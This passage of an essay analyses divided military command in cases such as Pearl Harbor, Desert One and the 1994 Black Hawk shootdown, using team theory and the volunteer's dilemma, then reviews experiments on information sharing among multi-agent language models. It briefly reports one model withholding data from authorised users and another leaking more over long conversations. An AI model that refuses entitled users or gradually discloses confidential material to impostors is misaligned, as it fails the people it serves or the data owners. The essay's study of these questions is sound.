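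The lines of authority divided below him. The air component commander had full operational control of the fighters and of the AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew was supposed to track and direct everything in the area. He had only tactical control of the helicopters, so he could direct their movements on a mission, but an Army headquarters controlled them in all other respects. Command was similarly unclear at Desert One.

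The helicopters entered the no-fly zone about an hour before the fighters. The written rules required the fighters to search the zone before anyone else went in, but the helicopters were exempt, and nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters were also on a different radio frequency and were sending the wrong identification code. The F-15 pilots twice reported an unknown contact to the AWACS, whose crew knew that Black Hawks were in the zone but did not say so. The lead pilot flew past once and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "tally two", meaning only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot then fired a missile.

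The president of the Air Force's investigation board said the chain of events leading to the accident began with a breakdown of clear guidance from the task force to its components. A later Air Force task force emphasized individual errors more, citing the AWACS crew's failure to give an accurate picture and the pilots' misidentification. Both explanations can be true, since one official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes.

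Some of those mistakes were about authority. The pilots were supposed to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer on board the AWACS, who could have stopped the attack, but they didn't. A week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored such an officer when he told them to break off an interception. The air component commander testified that the officer had no power to decide such matters, but GAO found that he did.

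Surveillance coverage also had a gap. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, report that the AWACS surveillance crew believed their responsibility ended at the zone's southern boundary, the 36th parallel. The other controllers thought the surveillance crew had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported that view.

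### Practical drift

The best-known explanation of the shootdown is in *Friendly Fire*, by Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour. According to the book's table of contents, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, the pilots had an ambiguous view of the helicopters and interpreted it according to what they expected and wanted to see. The AWACS crew shared responsibility so widely that nobody took it, and the task force divided its work among several units without properly integrating it again.

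Snook connects these accounts with what he calls practical drift, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adapts the rules to suit its own work, which makes sense locally and causes no trouble while the units have little to do with one another. Then something unusual makes them depend on each other, and each expects the others to follow rules they gave up long ago.

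The handling of the helicopters seems to fit this description. One AWACS controller was supposed to hand each aircraft over to a second controller when it entered the zone. Helicopters usually stayed close to the boundary, so two handovers on a short trip probably seemed a waste of effort, and crews had got into the habit of leaving them with the first controller. On 14 April the helicopters flew deep into the zone, and the controller responsible for it did not know they were there.

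Leveson and colleagues accept much of this but dispute part of Snook's account. Snook attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that had interfered with communication between the two controllers. They reply that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side. They put more weight on the structure of the task force, in which nobody below the task force commander controlled both the helicopters and the fighters. A reorganisation after September 1991 eliminated the post that had linked the Army and air headquarters, and nobody replaced it.

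The top commander tried to find out what was happening below him. He regularly flew as a passenger in the Black Hawks and thought the AWACS was monitoring them well. He also flew F-16 fighters and saw the helicopters' schedule at F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every squadron had it. But the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedule, and the F-15 squadron's leader had not. Having one commander over everyone did not help, because he had good reason to think there was no problem to fix.

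Drift can also happen within a single service. In December 2024 the Navy cruiser Gettysburg, which was coordinating air defence for a carrier, shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) compares that accident with the one Snook studied.

### Shared command that worked

Provide Comfort was also a success for a long time. When the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs sent the accident report to the Secretary of Defense, he noted that crews had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. They did so under American and Turkish co-commanders, while the Turkish, French and British forces stayed under the operational control of their own national commands. The president of the investigation board thought the operation had effectively deterred Iraq. If the helicopters had taken a different route that morning,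 its command arrangements might never have attracted attention.

The arrangement worked for three years, though it was probably more dangerous than its accident record suggested. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar on to them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They got the radios to do so only after the shootdown.

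The invasion of Grenada in October 1983 was another success with awkward command arrangements. The Department of Defense's *Operation URGENT FURY* explains that Vice Admiral Joseph Metcalf commanded a joint task force from all the services and divided the island into two zones. The Pentagon sent an Army general, Norman Schwarzkopf, to advise him on ground forces. As an adviser without a command of his own, Schwarzkopf was in much the same position as Gast in 1980, although there is less evidence that Schwarzkopf's role confused anyone.

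The preparations shared other faults with Desert One. According to Defense Media Network, no plan existed beforehand, the best map was based on a 1936 British naval chart, and secrecy restrictions severely hampered the planning. The military writer Dwight Jon Zimmerman quotes General John Vessey, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying that the planning took about 48 hours and that things went wrong, "but generally the operation was a success". American forces were much stronger than the defenders and could succeed despite mistakes that would have caused the rescue in Iran to fail.

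### The reforms and their results

Washington first addressed the divided command in Hawaii in December 1941, the same month as the attack, by putting the Army and Navy forces there under a single commander, the admiral in charge of the Pacific Fleet. By early 1942, according to TIME's *Unity of Command*, both services were vigorously endorsing Roosevelt's moves to coordinate their commands, which they had resisted for years.

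It is hard to say whether unified command made Hawaii safer, because Japanese carriers never attacked Oahu again. By then the country was also at war, Kimmel and Short were gone, and everyone knew an air raid was possible. Any of these changes would have made the defenders more alert even under divided command.

Congress made broader changes with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which gave the unified commanders much firmer authority over the forces of every service under them. The Act also confirmed that their orders came from the President through the Secretary of Defense, made the Chairman the principal military adviser, and required most officers to serve in a joint post before becoming a general or admiral. Special Operations Command, a permanent headquarters for the special forces of every service, followed in 1987. It was larger than the standing task force that Holloway's group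 had recommended. Radvanyi credits Desert One with helping to bring about both reforms, and Zimmerman says Grenada helped bring about the Act.

The evidence that the reforms improved results is thin. In 1992 Valliere thought it was too early to judge, though he saw recent successes as grounds for optimism. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Pittman predicted that the next mission like Desert One would be no more cohesive, because special operations forces still did not really train together.

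The armed forces had also improved in ways that had little to do with command. Radvanyi calls the American military of 1980 a "hollow" force. Cuts after the Vietnam War had left it short of people, equipment and experience in special operations. Stewart's *Operation Urgent Fury* describes how the Army spent much of the decade after Vietnam rebuilding itself with volunteers. Defence spending also rose sharply in the early 1980s. Better troops and equipment would probably have improved results under the old command system as well. The success in Grenada, for example, came three years before the Act.

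The Black Hawk shootdown came eight years after the Goldwater-Nichols Act. The law had given the task force commander all the authority he needed, but there was confusion lower in the chain of command. Afterwards the Chairman told every unified commander to check that his joint task forces were following published doctrine, and GAO records that the Joint Staff found shortcomings in how military colleges taught the subject. Most of the immediate corrections in Iraq were practical. The task force put helicopter flight times in the daily flying orders, fitted the helicopters with radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. It also appointed an Air Force colonel solely to command the air component.

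### Command and outcome compared

| Command arrangement | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| One commander, clear lines of authority | Mogadishu, 1977 | Clark Field, 1941; Son Tay, 1970 |
| One commander, unclear lines below him | Grenada, 1983 | Desert One, 1980; Black Hawk shootdown, 1994 |
| Divided or shared command | Japanese air attacks on Luzon, 1941; Provide Comfort as a coalition, 1991 to 1994 | Hawaii, 1941 |

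Every cell contains at least one operation, so a single commander with clear authority is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

The table can't show how much clear command improves the odds of success. The operations were chosen for contrast, so the number in each cell isn't meaningful, and they differed enormously in difficulty. Some are hard to place. Son Tay would move to the other column if operations were classified by how well the force performed, and Provide Comfort appears twice because the coalition accomplished its mission but its American forces shot down their own helicopters.

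The details of individual cases are better evidence than the totals. Investigators traced the missing 1994 helicopter schedule from the officer who obtained it to the squadron that never received it, and identified the liaison post that might have passed it on. This is good evidence that unclear command contributed to that accident, whatever happened in the other operations. Clark Field is good evidence that a warning can get lost in much the same way when the chain of command is clear.

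## Which costs come from divided authority and which from human limits

Confused authority and ordinary human weakness acted together at both Pearl Harbor and Desert One, so it is hard to separate their effects by studying what happened. It helps to imagine replacing every officer with an agent that communicates perfectly and never tires, while keeping the same principals. Any problems that would disappear came from human limits.

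In Hawaii the agents would replace everyone from Kimmel and Short down to the privates at the radar set, while the War and Navy Departments kept sending separate instructions. In Iran they would replace Vaught and everyone under him, while the Joint Chiefs and the services stayed in place. The agents would immediately share any fact with anyone their principals allowed to have it. They would ask questions without feeling awkward and could recognise one another in the dark. Their judgement would be no better than the officers' was, so they could still expect Japan to strike somewhere else.

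Some costs unrelated to divided authority would remain. The agents in Hawaii would have too few patrol planes to search the whole ocean, and the agents over Iran would keep radio silence because an enemy might be listening. The test therefore needs a second step, replacing the several principals with one. Divided authority causes the costs that remain after the first step but disappear after the second. The shortage of planes and the radio silence would remain after both.

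### Shared aims and conflicting aims

Two branches of economics help to predict which costs the agents would remove. The first is team theory, which Marschak and Radner (1958) were developing in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. The theory covers who should decide what, who should know what, and which rule each member should then follow. *Incentives in Teams* points out that the members' shared aim can simply be that of the organisation's head, which suits a military force.

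The two warnings on the morning of 7 December illustrate what a team can lose by not talking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack comes on one morning in 100. On the morning of an attack, each service has an 80% chance of receiving a suspicious report. On a quiet morning each has a 5% chance of receiving a false one, and one service's report has no bearing on the other's. An officer who holds one report and knows nothing of the other service's should put the chance of an attack at

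(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 14%

An officer who holds both should put it at

(0.01 × 0.8²) / (0.01 × 0.8² + 0.99 × 0.05²) = 72%

If an alarm is worth raising only when an attack is more likely than not, two officers with one report each will both sensibly keep quiet. If they pooled their reports, they would raise the alarm in 64% of attacks and on only one in 400 mornings without an attack. Their goals would not have to change. In team theory, better communication can completely remove the loss caused by divided information.

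It helps less when the principals want different things. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several principals who independently try to influence one agent. One example is a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and the financial vice-presidents of a firm. The principals can see the outcome but not what the agent does. Each offers a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent responds to the total.

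In this model, uncoordinated principals pay no more in total than it takes to get the agent to do what it ends up doing, because any one of them can cancel out the others' offers and substitute a cheaper total. But they may get the agent to do the wrong thing. Where results depend on the agent's effort, each of *J* principals weighs the full extra cost of encouraging more effort against only 1/*J* of the extra benefit, so under fairly natural conditions the agent does too little. Bernheim and Whinston found that this further loss generally arises only where hidden action would have been costly even to principals who cooperated fully.

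That qualification matters here because a tireless agent may not care which job it does. If it doesn't, then in the model having several principals causes no loss. But this result depends on the principals being able to outbid one another with money, so that the agent's effort goes where it is worth most to them as a group. The Army and the Navy could not bid for patrol planes, and orders cannot be added up like payments. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) develops a version of the model for parties who cannot simply transfer their gains to one another, and applies it to government policy. Two services that want the same forty drones on the same night are in that position. Perfect communication would let them discover the conflict sooner but would not remove it.

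Bernheim and Whinston suggested two remedies besides getting the principals to cooperate. An outsider could pay the principals in a way that aligned their aims. Or an intermediary could collect all their offers and make a single offer to the agent, much as a joint commander turns the wishes of several services into one set of orders. The second remedy works only if the principals cannot deal with the agent directly. According to Odom, Vaught lacked that protection because the Chairman had placed his own men inside the task force.

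### Sorting the five costs

| Cost | Closer theory | In Hawaii | In the Iran rescue | What perfect agents would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Team theory | Short thought the Navy was searching | Nobody had the job of investigating the rotor-blade warning | Tasks that no principal will pay for |
| Unshared information | Team theory | Short did not hear that Japanese carriers were missing | A pilot turned back without knowing of the clear air ahead | Facts that a principal forbids its agents to share |
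| Unrecognised authority | Team theory | The Army was unsure which admiral was responsible | Pilots did not know the men giving them orders | Cases in which the principals never settled who was in charge |
| Missing joint rehearsal | Team theory | The services never put their joint plan into effect before the attack | The whole force never rehearsed the final plan | Rehearsals that a principal will not allow |
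| Conflicting orders | Common agency | Bloch answered to both Kimmel and the Navy Department | Pittman worked for the Chairman and led Vaught's helicopters | Nearly all of them |

The examples in the last row are weaker than the others because the inquiries recorded no incompatible orders to either Bloch or Pittman.

The failures to share information show why the test needs its second step. Kimmel was free to tell Short about the missing carriers but did not, and a perfect agent in his place would have told him. The Navy in Washington also objected to the Army sending naval intelligence to Army commanders. Perfect agents would have respected that objection, and only a single principal over both services would have removed it.

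Confusion over who was in charge also came partly from human limits and partly from divided authority. At Desert One, an agent could have proved within seconds that it spoke for the on-scene commander. But during the first two months of training nobody had settled who led the helicopters, so agents would have had no decision to pass on. Rehearsal should become much easier, because agents that never tire could practise every night, perhaps in simulation, without gathering aircraft where an enemy might notice them. However, each service would have to let the other's agents see its plans.

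Kimmel and Short were only partly a team. Both wanted the fleet safe in harbour, but Kimmel also wanted to keep his patrol planes fresh for an offensive. The coverage gap is therefore the hardest of the five costs to classify, because it can arise when everyone wants a task done but would prefer that someone else do it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled that situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). One volunteer can provide something that benefits everyone, each party is better off if another volunteers, and all of them lose if nobody does. Diekmann connected the game with "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists Darley and Latané's term for what happens when each of several bystanders leaves an emergency to the others.

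Suppose each of *n* parties gains a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and any party that acts incurs a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They choose without seeing what the others have chosen. In the symmetric equilibrium, every party stays idle with the same probability *q*, and none could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

A party that acts is sure of *b* − *c*. A party that stays idle gets *b* unless all the others are idle too, so on average it gets *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)). The parties will leave the choice to chance only if the two are worth the same, which requires

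*q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*

so each party's chance of staying idle is

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

which is the formula Diekmann (1993) gives. The chance that all *n* stay idle is *q*^*n*, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If acting costs 30% of what it is worth, the results are as follows.

| Parties | Chance that each one stays idle | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 9% |
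| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 74% | 22% |
| 10 | 87% | 26% |

The first row does not come from the formula. A party on its own acts because acting is worthwhile and nobody else will do it. When there are two parties, each has some reason to wait for the other, and sometimes both wait.

Failure becomes more likely as the number of potential volunteers grows. For any one party, the chance that all the others stay idle must equal *c*/*b*, here 30%, whatever the size of the group, because the party would certainly act if that chance were higher and certainly wait if it were lower. The chance that nobody acts is this 30% multiplied by the chance that the remaining party also stays idle. Each party is more likely to stay idle in a larger group, so the chance that nobody acts rises towards 30%.

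On average, each party ends up with *b* − *c*, the same as if it always did the job itself, so it gains nothing by gambling like this. The risk of wasted effort is only part of the problem. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) found that larger groups are still more likely to fail when several parties may offer to do the job but only one has to do it.

Assigning a task to a named party keeps it from going undone. If everybody knows that the task belongs to the Navy, the Navy knows that nobody else will do it, so it prefers to act and receive *b* − *c* rather than nothing. The Army can stay idle and receive *b*. Neither has a reason to change, so the arrangement holds without a commander to enforce it. There is one such equilibrium for each party that might have the duty, so the parties need some way to agree on which of them has it. Diekmann noted that they usually cannot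 reach any of these equilibria without coordination.

Taking turns works for the same reason and divides the work more fairly. If the Army acts on even dates and the Navy on odd ones, with *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.3, each party averages 0.85 a day instead of the 0.70 it gets by gambling, and the task never goes undone. Both parties must know the rule and agree on the date. *Let George Do It* notes that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome this kind of free-riding, so the probabilities in the table are best read as describing parties that have no convention to follow.

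### How well the game fits Hawaii

Some of the assumptions fit Pearl Harbor. The Army and the Navy were separate parties, one search of the ocean would have served both, searching took resources, and nobody in Hawaii could give orders to both services.

But the parties were not symmetrical, because the Navy had nearly all the suitable aircraft. The joint plan, though not yet in force, also assigned the search to the Navy. Kimmel held back because he had decided that the search's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, not because he was leaving it to Short. If *c* is larger than *b*, a party will not act even when it is alone.

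Kimmel and Short could each have found out what the other was doing. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that when parties can watch each other, each waits for the other to act, and the delay does harm. There is no sign that the two men were waiting in this way.

The volunteer's dilemma is a better fit for the smaller task of raising the subject. Either Kimmel or Short could have asked what the other was doing to keep watch, and both would have benefited from the answer, but each thought it a little improper to ask. That awkwardness was tiny compared with the benefit. If it was a twentieth as large, the game gives only a 0.25% chance that neither would ask. It is more likely that they underestimated the benefit because they thought an air raid very improbable. AI agents that felt no awkwardness would have asked and corrected their mistaken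 beliefs about each other's watch, though the gap in the watch might have remained.

### The case for overlap

In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau argued against giving every task exactly one owner. He began with an emergency landing he had been through, in which the pilot compensated for a rudder problem by using other parts of the plane. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

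He thought government reformers were wrong to treat all duplication as waste. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes, he relied on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable system out of unreliable parts by adding spares. If one lookout misses a raid 10% of the time, two lookouts who err independently both miss it 1% of the time, and three all miss it 0.1% of the time. Each extra lookout costs about as much as the last but divides the remaining risk by ten. Without spares, an organisation whose process has 100 necessary steps, each 99% reliable, completes it only 37% of the time.

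Landau also valued overlap because it helps reveal mistakes. He wrote that in an organisation with the absolute minimum of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). Someone with one navigation system has nothing to compare it with. If two systems disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three the majority suggests which.

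Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, noted that a Boeing 747 carried three inertial navigation systems and three pilots, counting the autopilot. They extended the argument for duplication to organisations. President Roosevelt deliberately let his agencies' responsibilities overlap and used one source of information to challenge another. Critics thought this messy, but it made it harder for any one agency to deceive him or itself. Landau and Chisholm accepted that only so much reliability is worth adding. They wanted planners to identify the failures that could destroy a whole programme and use duplication to guard against those.

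This is a serious objection to giving everything to one commander. If the officers in a single headquarters all agree, there may be nobody left to contradict them, and the officers in Hawaii had already decided that an air raid was unlikely. But to the extent that Roosevelt's method worked, it did so because the competing reports all reached him. On the morning of 7 December, nobody in Hawaii received both services' warnings in time to compare them.

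### Shared faults and neglected duties

Landau's arithmetic assumes that the parts fail independently and that adding one doesn't make the others worse. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned both assumptions in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gave three reasons why extra guards could make a site less secure. One fault can defeat all the guards, for example if one of them secretly works for the attackers. Guards may neglect their duty because they expect the others to do it. And managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

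Sagan illustrated the neglect of duty by assuming that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The chance that at least one guard does the job is then 84% with two guards, 83% with three, and 56% with five. With six it is zero, because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this collapse depends on subtracting from everyone's effectiveness for each extra guard. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the total climbs to about 92% with four or five guards and then declines slowly. He thought this more plausible because people experienced in protecting such sites do employ large numbers of guards. He added that extra guards might make the others more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight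 may run away. No public data showed which curve was right, though he thought mock attacks could provide some.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system built on Sagan's three hypotheses. The results supported two of them, that shared faults could make extra guards backfire and that neglect of duty made the system less efficient. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's own assumptions, it can show that his argument is consistent but not how often real guards behave like this.

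There is better evidence that a check can fail because two people share it. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, writes that in the 1994 shootdown the wingman could not see the helicopters clearly, and each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly. The procedure's designer would have counted two independent checks, but neither pilot made a sound identification. Sagan's point about shared faults also fits Hawaii, where two separate staffs made the same misjudgement about an air raid.

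### Duplicating a duty and splitting it

Landau's argument supports divided authority only where the authorities duplicate each other's work. In Hawaii, the Army and Navy split the work into near and distant patrols, and neither could stand in for the other.

Suppose each service succeeds at its job 90% of the time, independently of the other. If both have the whole task, at least one succeeds 99% of the time. If each has half and both halves are necessary, the task succeeds only 81% of the time, compared with 90% if one service did all of it. A force with two authorities can therefore be less protected than a force with one. The situation is even worse if its people wrongly believe they have a backup.

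Duplication brings back the volunteer's dilemma, because when either party's work is enough, each has a reason to leave it to the other. One answer is to explicitly assign each party the whole job and require it to report its own result, so that neither can use the other's work as an excuse. Someone also has to receive both reports and compare them.

Bunn mentions the two-man rule for nuclear weapons, which ensures that nobody is ever alone with one. The rule makes a wrongful act harder, because two people would have to be disloyal together. Requiring two people to agree before raising an alarm would make a missed warning more likely, since either could prevent the alarm by staying silent. For a system that can both warn and fire, it would make sense to let any one agent give the warning but require several to agree before it fires.

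### What changes when the agents are identical

AI agents may be better than officers at deciding who should act. Programmers can give every agent the same rule, such as "the available agent with the lowest serial number takes the task", and no agent will resent it or think it improper to ask. Two agents that know they are copies can also each work out that the other will reach the same conclusion, so they are choosing between both acting and both staying idle. Both acting is better, because it wastes some effort but doesn't leave the task undone.

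This works only if the copies weigh the same costs. Suppose the Navy's copy has orders to save the Navy's batteries and the Air Force's copy to save the Air Force's. Each then has a reason other than laziness to leave the northern approach to the other, because the cost *c* of covering it falls on the copy's own service. In biology, *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* reports that the problem persists even in groups of close relatives. Relatives are not exact copies, so this isn't direct evidence about AI agents, but it is a reason to doubt that similarity alone would solve the problem.

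The drawback of identical agents is that they share their mistakes. Two lookouts who each miss 10% of raids will together miss 1% if their errors are independent. Two copies of one system looking at the same data may miss the same raids, in which case they still miss 10% together. If half of each agent's misses come from a fault common to both and the rest are independent, together they miss about 5.3% of raids. A third copy lowers this only to about 5.0%, and adding more copies can't bring it below 5%.

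Agreement between copies of an AI system is also poor evidence that they are right. If two independent lookouts gave the same innocent explanation for a radar report, an officer would have more reason to believe it, but if the lookouts were copies of one system, the second opinion might add almost nothing. Two services that bought their systems from different suppliers would probably get more independent checks, unless the suppliers had trained the systems on much the same data.

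## Experiments on AI agents with split information, duties and instructions

AI agents often fail to pass on facts that their principals let them share, even when nothing prevents them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on large language models, which are programs that learn to write text by processing huge amounts of it. A model becomes an agent when software lets it act, for example by searching files, running code or sending messages to other agents. The experiments are small and artificial, but researchers can repeat them many times and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with Pearl Harbor or Desert One.

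### Evidence divided among agents

In 1985 the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile, a test of how well groups pool what they know. All members share some facts, and each also has facts that the others lack. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and only the combined private facts point to the right one. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, cites a 2012 analysis of many such experiments on people. In that analysis, groups talked much more about the shared facts than the private ones, and they found the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

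Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) wrote or adapted 65 tasks of this kind for AI agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents must choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. North Hill, which can still be reached by its driveway, is the right choice, but no agent can work this out alone. The submarine and radar reports on 7 December were similar, since each was easy to explain away without the other.

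Li and colleagues first gave three tasks to groups of people and to groups of agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

| Share choosing correctly | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Facts divided, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts divided, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Every fact given to everyone | 60.4% | 73.3% |

The agents reasoned better than the people when given all the facts, but they were worse at pooling facts. Among people, discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the first and last rows, compared with about 31% among agents.

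The full test covered 15 models, with ten sessions per task. On average, groups with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% with divided facts and 98.1% with all of them. Among the other models, individual reasoning skill poorly predicted group performance, and versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

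The agents' main difficulty was sharing what they knew. When, on 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Prompting alone worked less well. In a separate experiment on three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 36.7% when warned that their information might differ and 46.7% when told to share all of it.

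In the main test, the agents did not know that others held different facts. A navy's agents would presumably know that the air force had its own sensors, so the 36.7% measured with the warning is the fairer comparison for a military force, though it comes from one model and three tasks.

The agents also did better when they followed a simple procedure. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% on the 18 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 17.3% to 72.7%. The improvement may be smaller on other tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's starting score on these 18 was unusually low compared with its average of 55% across all 65 tasks without any procedure.

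Adding agents seemed to make it harder to pool information. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The trend is uncertain because each larger group size was tested on only five tasks.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share facts more readily. The results may still be a reason to test newer models in groups, because most of these models would have passed an individual test with all the facts, and that test would not have shown how badly they did together. The planners of the Iran rescue took a similar risk when they relied on crews who had practised mostly in separate places.

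### Facts that only some people may have

Compulsory disclosure works in a laboratory because every agent is permitted to see every fact. Two services would not usually allow that. Their agents would have to share what each person was entitled to know and withhold the rest.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on tasks that included guarding confidential material, such as a salary database, while several simulated users asked about it. Only some of the users had permission, and some of the others lied about their authority. The researchers gave each model one score for protecting the material and another for helping the users entitled to it.

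OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protection but only 60.4 for helping authorised users. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for protection and 84.1 for helping authorised users. Its protection score was 99.7 in the first round and fell as the conversation continued to the tenth. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had the best balance, with 98.1 for protection and 92.9 for helping authorised users.

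An agent that withholds too much or one that leaks too much could harm a force. An agent like GPT-5.6 Sol would keep secrets well but might refuse a pilot the weather report he was cleared to have. The radio rules over Iran similarly kept weather information from the pilot of helicopter 5. An agent that leaked a little more with each request would look safe in a short test but be dangerous on a patrol lasting weeks.

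The same researchers tested whether agents would ask for information they lacked. A model had to arrange a meeting among simulated users who did not all state their availability at once. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 80.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 69.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68.5%. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2% of the time when users gave all their constraints at the start, compared with 75.0% when they gave only some. An older model, Llama 3 70B, often fixed a time before it had heard from everyone. A model presumably doesn't feel awkward about asking, as Kimmel and Short did, but it may still not ask. The exact rates are uncertain, because Yang and colleagues found that success depended on which model played the users.

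### Work divided among agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the most widely used classification of failures in groups of AI agents. The researchers collected more than 1,600 records of runs on seven popular systems, and identified 14 types of failure from a close study of 150 records. Agreement between their human labellers was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

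*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the three groups of failure types: faults in the design, including unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as failed communication or conflicting objectives; and missing or inadequate checks on the work. According to *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the classification, misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of failures, including 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification and 1.9% for ignoring what another agent said.

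*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also found that incorrect checks were the clearest sign of a failed run in newer models. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, they appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, the figures were 94% and 50%. Repeated steps were common in both failed and successful runs.

These counts are only indirect evidence about coverage gaps. They include unclear roles and missing checks, but do not show whether an agent left a job undone because it believed another agent was doing it. The causes of failure are also uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing groups of agents, found that failed runs often finished without any error signal, and that AI systems used as judges disagreed about why the same run had failed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer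 classification, which still needs testing on agents in ordinary use.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is more informative about coordination because it reports a controlled comparison. The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tools and computing budget, and varied how the agents worked together. The tasks came from six existing tests, covering web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and computer administration. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement. Most combinations had 50 to 100 tasks, but those for software repair and computer administration had only 20.

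| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | Not applicable |
| Several agents, no communication | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Several agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| A central agent directing the others | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| A central agent, with the others also talking directly | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |

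The third column estimates how much extra computing work coordination failures created, not how often agents failed. Its figure for agents that did not communicate, 17.2, is about four times the figure for agents with a central agent, but their failure rates were 63.0% and 53.7%. The 17.2 is also puzzling, because agents that never communicated had no coordination failures. Kim and colleagues also compared the number of failed tasks with a single agent's, and the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. By the average success rates in the table, it is 1.18 for the agents that did not communicate and 1.01 for those with a central agent.

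Communication therefore helped, but a central coordinator did no better overall than agents debating as equals. This is some evidence for mutual cooperation, though the conditions were favourable because the agents shared a goal and the software required them to communicate. Kimmel and Short had partly different aims, and nobody made them compare what they were doing.

The average also combines very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, which agents could split into separate lines of research, central direction raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On Minecraft planning, where each step depended on the last, it cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%, because the agents used their budget on messages about work that one of them could have done alone. However, agents with a central coordinator left out needed facts less often, at a rate of 8.3% compared with 24.1% for agents that did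 not communicate.

The arrangement in the last row of the table faintly resembles unclear command. Agents took direction from the centre and also dealt with one another, and misunderstandings of messages and clashes over who should do what became much more common. The experiment compares ways of organising a team, but even these agents had only one principal, so it does not test what happens when two services want different things from the team.

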